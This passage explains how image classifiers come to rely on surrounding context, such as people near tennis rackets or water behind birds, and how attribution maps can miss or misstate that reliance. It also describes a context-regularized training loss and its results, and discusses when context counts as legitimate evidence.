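*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes a tennis-racket classifier that behaves more like B. Plumb and colleagues sorted unedited photographs by whether they contained a racket, a person, both or neither. The classifier found 86.6% of rackets when a person was present and 41.2% when nobody was. In photographs without a racket, the presence of people changed its accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points. When Plumb and colleagues covered the people in photographs that had both, the classifier's answer for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time. Covering people makes a photograph unnatural, and rackets photographed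 without players may be harder to see, but the two tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement is convincing.

As in any removal test, the fill can affect the scores, so the edit needs its own control. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a control in which the same editing program redraws the picture without removing anything. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut objects out and pasted them back onto their own surroundings. This alone changed the number of correct answers by more than 8 out of 800 for 6 of 20 classifiers.

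Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, adapted the neighbour-only step to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They erased an object, left the objects that usually appear with it, and asked whether the erased object was there. They also asked about an unrelated absent object in the same picture, because some models answer yes to almost any question, and subtracted that error rate from the error rate for the erased object. The difference predicted which models would report absent objects in unedited photographs, which suggests that edited pictures can reveal a weakness that also affects answers about real ones.

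### The four outcomes

| Map marks the neighbour | Score depends on it | Conclusion | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The map is right that the classifier uses context | Decide whether this context is acceptable, and retrain if not |
| Yes | No | The map is wrong about the neighbour | Run the class-switch test and try another method |
| No | Yes | The map misses evidence | Look at negative values, and don't use the map to rule out reliance on context |
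| No | No | The map and the classifier agree | Test other neighbours and the background |

The score has to match the map: the logit for a logit map, and the margin for a difference map.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) give evidence for the second row in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of pictures. In the first set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had one, and in the third, none did. The watermark helps to identify dogs only in the first set. Networks trained on that set relied on it, since their chance of scoring a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% to 79% on test pictures where the watermark was equally common for both animals.

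Yet five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of relevance propagation, gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance in all three groups of networks. The watermark's role in training, whether linked to the class or merely common, explained at most 3% of the variation.

This is strong evidence that a bright region needn't be a learned shortcut, but weaker evidence that the region had no effect on the score. Networks trained on pictures without watermarks also did slightly worse when half the test pictures had them (87% against 90%), so the watermark affected these networks and a map could correctly highlight it. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which hides whether the watermark counted for or against the class.

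The case in the third row is more dangerous because the map looks reassuring. Plumb and colleagues found that a classifier missed a tennis racket when they removed the person from the picture, and still reported a racket when they removed the racket. Yet a reader could conclude from the gradient map for "tennis racket" that the person didn't matter. They also found that a cat in the picture can count against "tie", which a map that sets negative values to zero can't show.

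Sometimes a classifier makes a mistake because something is missing from the photograph, and a heatmap cannot highlight what is missing. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to use a red patch in its training pictures to tell sheep from cows. It then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. Erasing objects from this picture would not reveal the cause either, so the tester would have to add the patch and see whether the classification changed.

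### How much classifiers depend on context

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, looked for the worst cases in COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with 171 object and background categories. For a category $b$ and a possible neighbour $z$, they computed

$$\text{bias}(b,z) = \frac{\text{average probability of } b \text{ in photographs with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average probability of } b \text{ in photographs with } b \text{ but not } z}.$$

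The 20 selected pairs had the highest ratios among frequent neighbours and included skis and people. Skis appeared with a person in 2,209 photographs and without one in only 29. For these 20 categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a mean average precision of 66.2% when the usual neighbour was present and 24.5% when it was absent.

Reliance on context probably doesn't account for the whole gap of 42 points. Average precision tends to fall when fewer photographs contain the object, and objects can look different when photographed without their usual companion. Singh and colleagues note, for example, that skateboards without riders appear from more varied angles. The gap is reproducible, at least on a related task. When *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) repeated the experiments on animal attributes, the score for "white" was 86.3% with its usual companion "ground" and 27.5% without,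 close to the original 85.8% and 24.8%.

Not every pair of objects shows dependence this strong. Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs of COCO objects by hiding one object and checking whether the classifier's answer for the other changed. It changed at least 40% of the time for only 29 pairs, about 1%. Some of those pairs, such as toothbrush and person, appeared together no more often than chance would predict, so counting how often objects appear together cannot replace testing the classifier.

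Newer models have the same weakness. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on COCO photographs in which an object appeared with either typical or unusual other objects. Across five families of models, scores were 5.4 to 11.0 points lower when the other objects were unusual. OpenCLIP, which was trained on about five times as many images as CLIP, had a larger gap (11.0 points against 9.5).

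They also generated scenes with pairs of objects that never appear together in COCO's training photographs. The share of objects that people named was 1 percentage point lower in these scenes than in scenes with one object, while the share that a fine-tuned DINOv3 model recognised was 31 points lower. The extra objects alone don't explain the model's drop. Adding four objects that typically appear with the first lowered the model's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, from 91.3 to 88.6, but adding four unusual ones lowered it from 92.0 to 48.0.

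Backgrounds also affect accuracy. Li pasted objects from eight categories onto eight kinds of background, and used one group of ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest way to pair categories with backgrounds. On new photographs, 14 other classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest pairing. Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, caused most of the difference.

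### Training a classifier to ignore the background

Setpal and Liu's waterbird classifier is an extreme case, because the background predicted the label perfectly in training. Their ResNet-50 was right on 98% of test photographs with the usual background and 41% of those with the backgrounds switched. Guessing would have scored 50%, so with switched backgrounds the classifier's answer matched the background more often than the bird.

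They changed the training loss to discourage this. Their starting point is the difference map $C_{c,r}(p)$, the contribution of cell $p$ to the lead of the correct class $c$ over class $r$. Let $m(p)$ be 1 in cells that contain the object and 0 elsewhere. The new loss, context-regularized cross-entropy (CR-CE), is

$$\ell = \log\sum_r \exp\Big(\sum_p \big[-m(p)\,C_{c,r}(p) + (1-m(p))\,|C_{c,r}(p)|\big]\Big).$$

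Ordinary cross-entropy has $-C_{c,r}(p)$ in every cell, so any evidence for the correct class lowers the loss. The new loss increases with evidence from the context, whichever class that evidence supports.

Suppose a bird contributes 1 to the lead of "waterbird" over "landbird" and the water contributes 3. The ordinary loss is $\log(1+e^{-4})$, or 0.02, so training on it would barely change the network. The new loss is $\log(1+e^{-1+3})$, or 2.13. If the bird contributed all 4 units, both losses would be 0.02.

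The table gives results for ResNet-50 with the usual 7 by 7 feature grid. Spawrious contains generated pictures of four dog breeds, and Hard-ImageNet contains 15 ImageNet classes with strong context.

| Test | Cross-entropy | CR-CE |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual backgrounds | 98.7% | 94.4% |
| Waterbirds, switched backgrounds | 41.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet, original photographs | 82.9% | 81.9% |
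| ImageNet, replaced backgrounds | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| Spawrious, hardest new backgrounds | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| Hard-ImageNet, object visible | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| Hard-ImageNet, object greyed out | 82.4% | 50.1% |

In the last row, lower is better because the object is hidden. The new loss helps a lot, but 50.1% is still far above the 7% expected from guessing among 15 classes. A likely reason is that the loss penalises only cells outside the object, while features in the object's own cells can still carry information about the surroundings. The outline of the grey shape can't be the main reason, since covering the object with a plain rectangle gave a similar 45.8%.

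The method requires the object's location in every training photograph, but not after training. Waterbirds and Hard-ImageNet come with object masks, and for the other two datasets Setpal and Liu used masks from existing segmentation models. How well the loss tolerates poor masks depends on the dataset, although they describe it as tolerant. When they distorted the masks to overlap the originals by about half, accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 72.6% on Waterbirds with switched backgrounds, but from 87.5% to 82.2% on the hardest Spawrious test. On ImageNet with replaced backgrounds, it fell from 75.8% to 74.9%, which removed most of the gain over ordinary training.

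Pasting each training object onto backgrounds from other classes did better on Waterbirds, with 90.6% accuracy on switched backgrounds. But on the hardest Spawrious test, the same pasting cut the accuracy of ordinary training from 81.5% to 43.0%. Waterbirds has only two kinds of background, so pasting reproduces its test conditions almost exactly, and success there is weak evidence that the method works on harder problems.

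### When the network changes and the method doesn't

After training with the new loss, the share of the difference map outside the object fell from 46% to 13% on Waterbirds. The same method drew the maps before and after, so they are better located because the network's weights changed. The earlier maps correctly showed that the background had a large influence, as the classifier's collapse on switched backgrounds confirms.

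A pointing game would score the later maps higher, and someone could easily credit the explanation method for the improvement. To compare two explanation methods, an engineer has to apply both to the same frozen network. To compare two ways of training, the engineer should keep the explanation method fixed and also use a test that doesn't involve maps.

That last test matters because the loss penalises the same quantity that the map displays. On ImageNet, the share of the map outside the object fell from 32% to 15%, but accuracy on replaced backgrounds rose by less than one point. Singh and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a network to reduce the overlap between the CAM maps of classes such as "skateboard" and "person". They foresaw that the two maps might move off both objects, so they added a term that kept each map near its original place. The score on images without the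 usual neighbour rose only from 24.5% to 26.4%, and the score on images with it fell from 66.2% to 64.9%.

### Context as legitimate evidence

A classifier that uses context is not necessarily faulty. People also use the surroundings to recognise an object that is small, blurred or half hidden. Singh and colleagues' more successful method made the network recognise an object without context only in photographs where the object's usual neighbour was missing. The network scored 28.8% without the neighbour and 66.0% with it, and kept almost all the benefit of context.

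Shetty and colleagues distinguish harmless from harmful dependence on context with two examples from a network that labels every pixel in images of streets or rooms. Erasing a plant changed the labelling of its pot in 50% of cases, often to "trash can". They consider this reasonable because an empty pot looks like a trash can. Erasing a car changed the labelling of the road or the sidewalk in just over 20% of cases. They call this undesirable because a self-driving car must tell the two apart on an empty street. The harmless dependence was stronger, so the size of the effect doesn't show whether it is acceptable.

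It helps to ask whether the association between a class and its context will hold wherever people use the classifier. *UNBOX* (2026), which describes in words what a classifier responds to, gives the example of ImageNet's "space bar" class and the phrase "typing at a keyboard". Almost every space bar is part of a keyboard, so this context will rarely mislead the classifier, while water behind a bird is less dependable.

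The harm a mistake would do matters too. In a program that sorts holiday photographs, using a tennis player to help find a half-hidden racket does little harm. Mohammad and Younis describe a building inspection in which a model checks whether the expected safety equipment is present. The room suggests that the equipment is there, but the inspector most needs the right answer when it is missing. For that use, the score must be low when only the neighbours are visible, even if context makes the model more accurate on average.
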